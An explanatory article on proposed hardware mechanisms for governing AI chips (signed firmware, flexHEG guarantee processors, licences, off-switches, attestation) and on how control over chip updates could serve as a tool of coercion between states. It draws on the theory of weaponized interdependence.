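# Control over AI chip updates as a means of coercion between states

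## How the rules on an AI chip could change after it is sold

Control over AI chip updates is the power to decide which changes to its low-level software a chip will accept after it is sold. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Governments that want to limit who has these chips have mostly used export controls, which apply at the point of sale. Some researchers have proposed chips whose permitted uses could also be changed years after delivery, so that rival states could hold each other to limits on dangerous AI development without opening their data centres to each other's inspectors. But whoever approves the changes could also restrict or shut off computing power in another country, so this power may resemble a state's control over a payment network.

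### Why a chip accepts some updates and rejects others

Firmware is the code that runs a device at the lowest level, beneath the operating system and the user's programs. It starts the chip and controls what the chip will do. A restriction written into firmware is hard to remove using the software that runs above it, so whoever can replace the firmware has much of the control over the chip's restrictions.

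Digital signatures let a chip check who approved an update. A vendor generates two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it builds into the chip. To sign a new version of the firmware, the vendor runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with the private key. The chip computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered a single character of the file, the check fails. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, though future quantum computers might make this possible for the methods now in common use. Update authority, the power to approve changes to a chip's firmware or rules, therefore rests with the holder of the private key, wherever the chip is.

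Recent NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the most widely used AI chips) already have a dedicated security processor that starts up from memory nobody can rewrite and sets up a chain of trust before any other firmware may run (Linux kernel documentation, *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections. With secure boot, a device runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. With rollback protection, the device also checks the firmware's version number against a value in secure memory and will not run anything older. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use the company's Secure AI feature have no supported way to return from version 1.8.0 of one server firmware to version 1.7.1.

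Neither protection is absolute. An attacker with physical access to the chip can briefly disturb its voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, and a chip without defences against this may accept unsigned firmware.

### The flexHEG design

A foreign government that wanted proof of how someone else's chips were behaving would need more than firmware signing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to provide that proof. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, presents the design as a substitute for a neutral inspector, which rival states would struggle to agree on.

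Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, block it or sign statements about it. For example, it could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount. If someone broke into the enclosure, a detection circuit would wipe the device's signing keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses across the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The designers would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

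The guarantee processor's firmware could also hold a ruleset that determines which computations the chip will run. One rule might block any operation that would take a training run past a fixed amount of computation. Another might require particular safety features in any model above a given size. The ruleset is optional, since owners could use the same hardware only to prove claims about their own work. Petrie and colleagues also leave open who could change the ruleset, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

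A ruleset fixed at the factory would be simpler and would give nobody power over the chip afterwards, but it would age badly. Early firmware will have bugs, and bugs in a restriction create loopholes. AI methods also change. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a fixed threshold, while the computation behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months. Evidence of danger may also arrive late. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, imagines a leading laboratory finding that an ordinary way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to make bioweapons. A new rule that applied only to chips sold after the discovery would not cover those already in use.

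### One update, from draft to expiry

Suppose the approvers (the states, blocs or companies whose signatures a chip requires) agree on a tighter limit for training runs. Engineers write the limit into a new version of the firmware, give it a higher version number and set it to expire after, say, three months. Each approver examines the file and signs it with its own private key. In the basic scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the approvers are major states or blocs, all of them must sign, and their public keys go into the guarantee processor when the manufacturer assembles the device.

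The signed file can travel by any route, including a storage device that someone carries into a data centre with no internet connection. The chip's guarantee processor then computes the file's fingerprint and checks the signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, it ignores duplicates and signers who are not on the chip's list, tests the rest against the stored public keys, and accepts the file once it has counted *k* valid signatures out of *n* possible ones. Rollback protection then stops the chip from going back to the previous version. An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures that the next update will need, so a buyer cannot assume that whoever holds update authority at purchase will still hold it five years later.

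An expiry date on the firmware compels owners to install updates they could otherwise ignore. A clock inside the device counts down, and when time runs out the chip locks down unless the owner has loaded a newer version. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip needs a fresh licence at intervals and each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with. In both cases the interval determines how long an owner can ignore a new rule. Three months is a long time in AI development, but shorter intervals mean more work for operators, especially those who keep their machines offline for security. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting at about a month, while bugs are likely, and lengthening the interval as the firmware becomes more stable.

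Rollback protection also prevents an owner from installing the new ruleset, letting the chip send a signed report that it is installed, and then quietly going back to the old one. Even with this protection, if there is no expiry date, a state could wait to install the new ruleset until everyone else had, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rule.

After expiry, a chip could fall back to a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of permitted computation that nobody can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues liken it to a bill of rights. It might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or running particular models that authorities have signed as safe. How much it would permit is unsettled. Ansari describes a scheme from the American research institute RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence lapses, which would make it practically useless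 to most owners. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline broad enough for most uses outside AI research and development, but they expect early versions of the technology to lack a baseline because building one is technically very hard. Approvers could not force owners to change a baseline, so any loophole in it would stay open.

### Four powers over a chip

Reporting on a chip, changing the rules for all chips, withholding a renewal and refusing a licence to one chip are separate powers, and a design can include one of them without the others. The term "kill switch", for a mechanism that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, describes only some of these powers.

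Reporting is the mildest form of control. In attestation, a chip produces a signed report about its identity, firmware, location or use. NVIDIA already offers attestation commercially. Software on the host server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, the GPU signs them, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Location reports rely on how quickly the chip replies to a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A failed check does not restrict the chip by itself, and whoever receives the result decides how to respond.

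A change to the ruleset applies to every chip that recognises the same keys. Petrie and colleagues count this generality as a safeguard, because a rule that applies to everyone is hard to use against anyone in particular. But Aarne and Petrie note that a formally general rule could still throttle a type of chip or model that one state uses more than the others.

An approver can let the current ruleset expire by declining to sign a renewal, which requires no new rule. This would normally affect the approver's own chips too, since they depend on the same signature. Aarne and Petrie see particular danger in an approver that has found a way around the mechanism on its own chips and then lets the ruleset expire on everyone else's. They propose letting a majority of approvers, or even one, extend the existing ruleset. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the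 damage if someone steals a key, but separate keys could also make withholding a renewal more targeted, because an authoriser would be able to renew one batch and let another lapse.

An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission that a particular chip needs in order to keep running. The authoriser, who issues the licences, can target a particular device or owner by refusing one. In Petrie's off-switch design, thousands of tiny security blocks would sit throughout the chip. Each block generates a random number, which is sent to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number alone, so an old licence or another chip's licence won't work. The block checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance, which falls by one unit with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small job that the chip needs,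 such as routing data. Petrie estimates that ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

The authoriser stops a chip by not replying to its requests. The mechanism has to work this way because an owner could block an incoming "off" signal by unplugging or shielding the chip. Location rules can give the same power less obviously. If a chip must hear from a trusted server before it will run normally, the server's operator can disable the chip by ignoring it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest anonymous requests and servers in several states as partial protection.

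### Who would hold the key

Cryptography can restrict a power to whoever holds a key, but it doesn't determine who should hold it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats the holder of the licence-signing key as the governing authority, and lists a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives as candidates. For AI chips, the vendor is the obvious first holder because it already signs the firmware. The vendor's home state could hold the key through a regulator, or leave it with the vendor and direct its use by law. Several approvers could also share the authority so that none could change the rules alone, but decisions would be slower.

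Petrie and colleagues write that whoever sets the rules "can also very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the ...". The choice of who holds this power may also be hard to reverse. A flexHEG update could replace the signers, but in Petrie's off-switch the public keys are part of the circuit and last as long as the chip does. Someone who stole a private key could license any number of chips, and if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently.

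### How much of this exists

The full flexHEG design is a proposal, and most information about how it would work comes from the people proposing it. They mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is a small part of the design. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

Ansari's survey of April 2026 gives a more detached view. It rates 20 hardware mechanisms, using "near-term" for those that need engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" for plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" for concepts with no clear route to construction. The ratings that bear on updates and licences are these:

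| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Verifiable claims from a flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Licences that an authority renews periodically | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand hostile states |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
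| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The survey is somewhat out of date on reporting. It says that the protected computing mode on GPUs, which supplies the signed reports, does not yet cover work spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA has released a version that covers servers with eight GPUs, though the largest training runs use thousands. In November 2026, NVIDIA said that its monitoring service, which reads data from chips without changing their settings, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

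Mechanisms for enforcing rules on AI chips remain largely policy proposals, according to earlier surveys and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a way to slow a chip by degrees with very little added circuitry. In a simulation of the NVIDIA A100, an older chip, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% on some AI workloads. If the method also worked on a physical chip, an authority could slow the chip partially instead of shutting it down.

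Introducing the hardware would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts in earnest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also expects chips that predate attestation to keep running through a long transition. New firmware might be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think it could make some existing chips depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. But the vendor would have to sign that firmware, and an owner who understood what it did could keep using the old version.

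## What weaponized interdependence means

Political scientists use the term weaponized interdependence for a state's use of its control over a central point in a global network to coerce others, such as when a government has a foreign bank removed from a payment network. The term comes from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026), Farrell traced the idea to an earlier book on privacy disputes between the United States and the European Union. Research for that book had led the two to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers.

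### How hubs form

Farrell and Newman start from research on large networks, which found that connections tend to concentrate in a few places. Many writers on globalization had instead expected it to spread power, because if everyone can connect to everyone else, no single party should be able to cut anyone off.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. In a model that the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, a network grows one node at a time, and a new node's chance of attaching to any existing node is proportional to that node's degree, the number of ties it already has. A node with twenty ties is twenty times as likely to gain the next one as a node with a single tie. Early leads grow, and eventually most nodes have a few ties while a handful, called hubs, have a great many, so an unusually large share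 of connections pass through them. Statisticians disagree about exactly how ties are distributed in such networks, but the argument holds as long as the distribution is very unequal.

Real networks also centralize for other reasons. A messaging service is worth more to a bank if other banks already use it, which economists call a network effect. One shared intermediary is also cheaper than thousands of separate links, and the operator of a well-connected node gains information that makes others want to deal with it. SWIFT served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted an efficient standard for their own banks and did not set out to build a global hub.

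Hubs are also hard to leave. Someone who dislikes Facebook can find a social network with better privacy, but they have little reason to move unless their friends move too. A challenger to an established hub has to offer something better and persuade many users to switch at about the same time. Farrell and Newman expect this lock-in to last for the short to medium term, and to end if the disadvantages of staying ever outweigh the benefits.

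Companies built most of these networks to save money, with no thought of foreign policy. The hubs ended up mainly in rich industrial countries, especially the United States, because American and other Western firms led in the relevant technologies while the networks were growing.

### Turning a hub into a weapon

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can coerce others through a hub only if it meets two conditions. It needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, so that it can give orders to whoever runs it. It also needs domestic institutions that can use that position, such as a law that compels companies to hand over records or an agency that keeps a blacklist and punishes violations. If several states share jurisdiction over the important hubs, they may have to act together.

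A state that meets both conditions can gather information about others from what passes through the hub. This is the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also coerce others by denying them access to the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. Its laws may allow it to do only one of these.

Britain had both abilities before the First World War. So much of the world's trade, finance and insurance ran through London that British planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. Britain also had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade depended on, and it planned extensively to use that monopoly against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless technology that did not need British cables.

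### Financial messaging and the internet

Farrell and Newman describe their evidence as a plausibility probe, which is more modest than a test across many cases. They wrote histories of financial messaging and the internet, using documents, earlier scholarship and interviews with policymakers. Both networks had a reputation for being decentralized, so finding hubs in them would be stronger evidence than finding hubs in a network such as a pipeline system.

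SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels and kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which exposed it to both European and American authorities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained its data by subpoena, and in 2012 American and European pressure together made it disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could easily have forced the disconnection alone. The EU had no equivalent of the Treasury's sanctions office and needed its members to agree unanimously, while the United States was dealing with an organization based in Europe. But in 2018 the United States again threatened SWIFT with sanctions over Iran, and SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections, which weakens the point about the United States.

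The United States needed no partner to gather intelligence from the internet. Roughly 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and by one estimate 70% of the world's web traffic passes through Northern Virginia. Under its PRISM programme, the US government compelled technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It also copied data in bulk with the help of telecommunications companies such as AT&T. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." Allies protested, but they also relied on the intelligence that the United States shared with them.

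However, the United States rarely used the internet to shut anyone out. It had legal powers over banks, but no comparable powers to order internet companies to exclude foreign users. Successive administrations also wanted an open internet, which they believed would spread democracy and help American firms.

The United States had the same economy and armed forces in both cases, so these cannot explain why it used exclusion in finance but held back online. A difference in institutions can explain it. But American officials also had reasons not to want exclusion online, so the comparison doesn't show whether they held back because they lacked the legal power or because they didn't want to use it.

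### How it differs from other economic pressure

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the best-known account of mutual dependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They argued that when many ties connect two countries, threats become less useful, because breaking those ties would hurt both. They knew that dependence could be lopsided, and that a state without a substitute for some import could be pressured. In later work they accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but they expected other hubs to appear and the imbalance to shrink. Farrell and Newman disagree mainly with that forecast, because they think important networks have become more centralized over time.

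The idea of one-sided trade dependence is older than that of weaponized interdependence. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain as much leverage as possible over its neighbours. He rejected the view that trade must be politically harmless because both sides enter it freely and benefit, according to three economists in Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026). The leverage Hirschman described operates between two countries, and the weaker one can reduce it by finding another trading partner. Drezner (2020) points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that a two-country relationship has more ways out than a network that everyone uses.

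Farrell and Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, distinguish traditional sanctions, which deny access to a domestic market, from newer ones, which deny access to the networks beneath the global economy. Market power comes from the size of a country's economy. A government can tell foreign companies to meet its conditions or lose access to its consumers. In an embargo, the government forbids trade between its own economy and the target. In both cases the target keeps its links with everyone else. But a bank that loses access to a payment hub may be unable to pay customers in dozens of countries that have no dispute with it.

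Ordinary sanctions work best when many countries join in and no sympathetic power supports the target. Drezner argues that both conditions matter less when a state controls a hub, because it can do serious harm alone and rivals struggle to build a competing network. Control of a hub also makes coercion less burdensome for the state that uses it, which makes allies more likely targets.

### Two hard cases

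Suppose one country has the world's only mine for some mineral, and every other country buys from it directly. The owner has Hirschman's kind of leverage over many countries at once, because a refusal to sell would hurt them. Judged only by its number of direct ties, the mine is a hub. However, Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, notes that the theory really concerns "betweenness centrality", a measure of how far a node acts as a broker between others that lack direct links. The mine isn't a broker, because nothing passes through it from one buyer to another. Buyers also gain nothing from each other's custom, and if a second mine opens, they can switch one at a time.

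Actual supply chains are less tidy, because a mineral may go into parts that many countries trade among themselves. Farrell and Newman treat some global supply chains as networks. They exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and cite the oil market as one with no single point of control. A sole supplier falls between these categories. During a dispute with Japan in 2010, China withheld exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. Drezner judges that this weakened China's ability to coerce in the long term, as one would expect if each buyer can switch suppliers without the others. Switching can be slow, though. In June 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was still complaining that China had "cornered the market".

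The other hard case is a hub whose host state lacks the legal power to exploit it. By the 2019 definition, such a state cannot weaponize the hub, however central it is. The EU was close to this position with SWIFT. But a state may gain the power later. The United States acquired new surveillance powers after 2001, and it pushed the EU to use authority that it probably would not have used on its own. Farrell and Newman think such changes can be restrained by people's fear that their own government will use a new power against them.

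Governments can also shut someone out of a hub without a formal power to do so, so the absence of a law is weak protection for anyone who depends on one. Stuster describes research by Natasha Tusikov on WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. After pressure from the US government, payment companies stopped handling its donations, Amazon disabled its cloud storage and it lost its web domain. This was exclusion through internet hubs, which American institutions supposedly could not arrange. WikiLeaks was only one organization, though, and informal pressure might fail against a whole country.

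### Criticisms and replies

Drezner, Farrell and Newman edited a volume in which other scholars applied the theory to energy, fighter aircraft, 5G networks and other fields. The results were mixed, and some of the sharpest criticism came from the editors. Drezner complains that, judging by public commentary, "anything and everything has been weaponized", and that analysts use the label to attract attention and inflate threats. Farrell and Newman agree that people now use the term more broadly than its original meaning allows. They would confine it to coercion that relies on the structure of a network, which excludes much of what people now call geoeconomics.

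Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist who contributed to the volume, objects that the theory measures power and pays too little attention to influence, meaning whether the target does what the coercing state wants. Drezner similarly notes that American financial sanctions had not brought concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties did work on European allies. He concludes that control of a hub makes states more likely to try coercion but does not guarantee success. These objections limit the theory but do not refute it, because the 2019 article was meant to explain which states can use these tools. Still, showing that a state has such leverage does little to predict what it will gain by using it.

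It is also puzzling that anyone would join a network that could be turned against them. Drezner suggests that members often fail to see the danger, and that the future coercer may not see it either. US Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions as counterproductive, and were later surprised by how powerful the sanctions were. Networks also attract members more easily if private companies or non-profit bodies build them, because these cause less alarm than governments do. States were visibly behind Russia's gas pipelines and China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure investment abroad, from the start, and Drezner finds little successful coercion in energy or transport. If he is right, a hub that governments openly design for control will have more trouble attracting members than SWIFT did.

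Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde question how unequal a network has to be for some members to coerce others. They studied the American decision to remove Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme and a German-led decision to block sales of the Eurofighter jet to Saudi Arabia. Power was spread fairly evenly in both programmes, but important members still managed to coerce others, though with greater drawbacks. Replacing Turkish suppliers was likely to cost the F-35 programme more than $1.5 billion, according to Stuster's summary, and Germany's decision angered Britain and France. Inequality may therefore affect how serious the drawbacks of coercion are more than whether coercion is possible.

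The longest-running dispute is over whether a dominant state drives others to build alternatives by overusing its hubs. The historian Harold James argues that it does: "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse." Farrell and Newman had warned of this in 2019. They thought the danger lay mostly with America's European allies, which were the most likely to control important nodes or to be able to build credible replacements. Stuster is less sure that overuse is the cause. He argues that a rising power such as China would probably build its own networks anyway, because the possibility of being cut off is reason enough. He considers the evidence inconclusive, and the early alternatives to SWIFT and the dollar had made little progress when he wrote.

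The journalist Ezra Klein, in the 2026 interview *The Most Important Foreign Policy Speech in Years*, describes an arrangement that suited America's allies as long as Washington did not use its leverage too much. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) reports that Edward Fishman, a sanctions expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports using chokepoints, but with discipline, because overuse could erode the foundations of American power.

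Another objection is that the theory itself could do harm. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Drezner argues that Washington exaggerates the danger of economic interdependence, and that this fear can be self-fulfilling because governments that treat globalization as a threat will adopt policies that make conflict between great powers more likely. Stuster worries about the same outcome, because rivals that retreat into separate networks lose the shared interests that give them a reason to avoid war.

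### When many states have chokepoints

The 2019 article was mostly about American power. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article by the same authors, treats a "framework deal" that Washington announced with China that June as the sign of a new era, in which others weaponize interdependence against the United States as it had long done to them. Farrell's summary of the article, *The twilight of tech unilateralism* in Programmable Mutter, adds that the United States is no longer the only power with technological and economic chokepoints and must adapt, and that the Trump administration was badly suited to doing so.

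China's strength in rare earths is central to this shift, but it fits poorly with the original attempt to keep the concept narrow. A dominant producer of metals looks more like the owner of the only mine than like SWIFT. One can defend the wider usage by arguing that modern manufacturing is itself a network and that rare earths enter it at a point few can avoid. But the more the term covers, the less we can learn about any new case from the history of SWIFT.

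In 2026 Farrell and Newman moved closer to their critics on the danger of escalation. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, argues that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure. The following month Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan argued in the essay "The Chokepoint Trap" that the search for economic security will end in geopolitical calamity. They still worry that one state will overuse its position, but now also that each government's attempt to protect itself can look like preparation for an attack and give its rivals a reason to do the same.

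### Conditions to check in any case

The theory and its criticisms suggest five questions about a supposed case of weaponized interdependence. If the answer to all five is yes, the state can probably coerce others through the network, though the target may still refuse to give in.

1. Do others depend on the hub to reach one another or a shared system, and not just to buy the host country's own product?
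2. Would a member that left alone lose a great deal, even if a technically adequate alternative existed?
3. Can the state give binding orders to whoever runs the hub, either alone or with partners that are likely to agree?
4. Does the state have the laws, agencies and political freedom to watch or exclude others, or could it soon acquire them?
5. Can it exclude the target without doing comparable damage to itself and its allies?

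## How control over chip updates could be used to coerce

Unlike an export ban, which stops chips that a country has not yet received, control over updates affects chips the country already owns and runs. By refusing renewals, an approver could take computing power away from a country years after it had paid for the chips. Most of the designs that would allow this are still proposals.

### Installed base and future supply

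A country might own 100,000 AI chips and replace a quarter of them each year. These numbers are illustrative, but a four-year working life is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a likely lifespan of three to six years in its *Methodology* for estimating chip sales.

If the country's only supplier bans exports, the country can't replace the roughly 2,100 chips that wear out each month. It still has about 94% of its chips after three months and 75% after a year, and it runs out after four years.

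Suppose instead that the supplier keeps exporting, but every chip needs a renewal every three months and the approver stops signing renewals. If the expiry dates fall evenly across the three months, about 1,100 chips stop working each day. Half the country's chips still work after 45 days, and none do after three months.

A baseline ruleset, which stays in force after expiry, would soften this. Suppose the baseline allows small jobs and running approved models, which together make up 60% of the country's AI work. Its hospitals and banks could keep using AI, but its laboratories would have to stop training large models. The table shows how much of its usual AI work the country could still do in each case, assuming that all chips do equal work and that, except under the export ban, the country can still replace worn-out chips.

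| Time since the measure began | Export ban | Renewals refused, no baseline | Renewals refused, baseline covers 60% of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 months | 94% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 year | 75% | 0% | 60% |

If the supplier refused renewals and banned exports together, the last figure would fall to 45%.

The harm from refusing to renew licences depends mostly on what the baseline still lets chips do. Petrie and colleagues describe a system in which authorities approve most popular models in advance, so only developers apply for licences and most chips bought to run AI never need one. Refusing renewals would hardly affect ordinary users under this system. But if expired chips fell to 1% of their performance, as in the RAND scheme that Ansari describes, the country's 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000.

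How quickly a country would lose the use of its chips depends on how their licences are renewed. If all the licences expired on the same date, the chips would all work until then and stop together. Petrie suggests that licences for his off-switch could last for days, which would leave time to repair a broken network connection. If three-day licences expired at evenly spaced times, half the chips would stop within 36 hours. If a licence covers a set amount of computation, as in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), an owner could make it last longer by running fewer jobs. But in Petrie's design the stored allowance resets to zero each time a chip powers on, so an owner could not save it for a crisis by switching chips off.

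A country under an export ban loses its share of the world's computing power faster than it loses chips, because other countries keep buying. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at that pace, a country that still had 75% of its chips after a year would have about 30% of its former share. But owners can make old chips last. The operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay use GPUs intensively for five or six years and then for several more in lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

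An export ban is better suited to holding a rival back over several years, while a refusal to renew could cause a crisis within weeks and so is more useful for forcing a particular decision.

### Forms of pressure

Refusing to renew is the bluntest option. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that authorities approve or deny renewals based on current risks, legal status or compliance with safety rules, and describes this as a pause button for dangerous AI development. But the chip checks only whether the signature is valid, so it would also stop if an approver withheld the signature over tariffs or a border dispute.

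Slowing the chips would let an approver apply pressure gradually. It could start with a 10% slowdown, see how the target reacted, and then go further or stop. A small slowdown is also less likely to provoke retaliation, and the approver could pass it off as a software fault. But a government wouldn't offer concessions to fix what it believed was a software fault, so the approver would eventually have to admit that it was slowing the chips.

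An approver could target a single country by refusing licences to its devices, if it knew which devices those were. With location checks, the owner of the trusted servers would not need to know this, because it could disable every chip in a country by switching off the servers nearby. Aarne and Petrie point out that such checks can work without letting the owner discriminate between devices, but this protects individual users better than it protects countries.

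Coercion would be easier to disguise if a rule applied to every country on paper but throttled a chip model that only one country had bought in bulk. The coercing state could defend the rule as a safety measure, and the target would struggle to prove otherwise. But dropping the rule as soon as the target made a concession on trade would reveal its purpose.

An approver could use attestation to gather information before it threatened anyone. A complete set of reports could show how many chips a country had, where they were and which firmware they ran. This is the panopticon effect applied to computing. The reports could help the approver find chips that a buyer had secretly resold, or identify the data centre whose loss would harm a government most. Even without reports, if each licence unlocks a fixed amount of computation, the approver could roughly estimate how much computing an owner does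 from the number of licences it requests. A sudden rise might indicate a large training run.

Aarne and Petrie argue that the verification they propose is deliberate, not arbitrary surveillance, because owners always know what they are reporting and can refuse. This protection depends on owners being free to refuse. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that governments could require new chips to report their location securely to function. An owner who refused would then lose the use of the chip. Anonymous reporting is vulnerable to similar pressure, since Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an authority could ignore any location request that did not identify the device.

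### Rules that bind the coercer too

A rule that applies equally to all chips is a poor tool of coercion unless the coercer can escape it. If a state with a million chips shared a ruleset with the country in the example and let it expire to force a concession, it would lose the use of ten of its own chips for every one the target lost.

The real distribution of chips is similarly lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. If one ruleset covered all those chips and expired, the United States would lose far more computing power than any other country, so few governments would believe an American threat to let it expire over a trade dispute.

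The threat is more believable if the coercer can keep its own chips running. It might have plenty of chips without the mechanism, a secret way around it, or an open exemption in the signing arrangements. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling anyone's chips would take a consensus among those states. This would protect a country with a friend in the group. But each member could also license its own chips, so if the members did agree to cut off an outsider, their own chips would keep running.

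Voting creates a different imbalance because only states with enough votes can veto a rule change. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs four to veto it. Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling majority could write rules against a state that lacked a veto, perhaps to make a leading AI developer share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, which would leave smaller states as the most likely targets.

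A state that can veto a renewal can demand something in return for its signature. No single approver could do this if a majority could extend the current ruleset, as Aarne and Petrie propose. But with only three approvers, two could still withhold an extension to extract something from the third. All three would lose computing power, so this would work only if the third had more to lose or less patience.

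### What a threat needs

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished coercion, which uses the prospect of harm to change what the victim chooses to do, from brute force, which takes or destroys something whatever the victim wants. Taking away a country's computing power is therefore not coercion in itself. A state that disabled an enemy's chips on the eve of a war would be using brute force. It would not need to demand anything, and it would do best to keep its ability secret until then. To coerce, a state would have to reveal enough of its power for the target to fear it.

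Schelling argued that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because people give in to avoid future harm. An approver that has shut down all of a country's chips has used up most of its threat. It can offer to restore them, but the country has already suffered the worst and may have begun to adapt.

In the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, which is meant to stop someone from acting, from what he called compellence, which is meant to make someone act. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, and it can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because nobody carries it out if it works. Compellence usually means starting the harm and continuing until the target complies, so the coercer must be able to bear its own losses for that long.

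Under a shared ruleset, a threat to let everyone's chips expire might deter a state from openly abandoning an agreement on dangerous AI, since all sides would hope never to see it carried out. The threat would be much less useful for compelling an ally to change its tax on digital services. Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc the ability to deliberately disable much of the others' computing power. They would not expect blocs to use this mutual veto regularly, but it would let states behind in AI bargain with the leaders to slow down or share technology.

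A targeted refusal is better suited to compellence because it is passive. Schelling observed that landlords who want a tenant gone seldom use force when they can turn off the water and electricity. A blockade works similarly. Little happens on the first day, no single moment warrants a violent response, and the victim has to decide when to end it. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on those supplies, so it complied.

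Refusing to sign an update would resemble Truman's message, and the target could likewise be an ally. But the threat would succeed only if the target knew what to do, believed the harm was coming, and believed that giving in would end it.

#### A clear demand

Schelling thought compellent demands were harder to make clear than deterrent ones, because "do something" doesn't specify what or how much. "Stop this training run" is a fairly clear demand, and attestation might show whether the target had obeyed. With a vague demand such as "Stop undermining our security", the two sides could argue for years over when to turn the chips back on.

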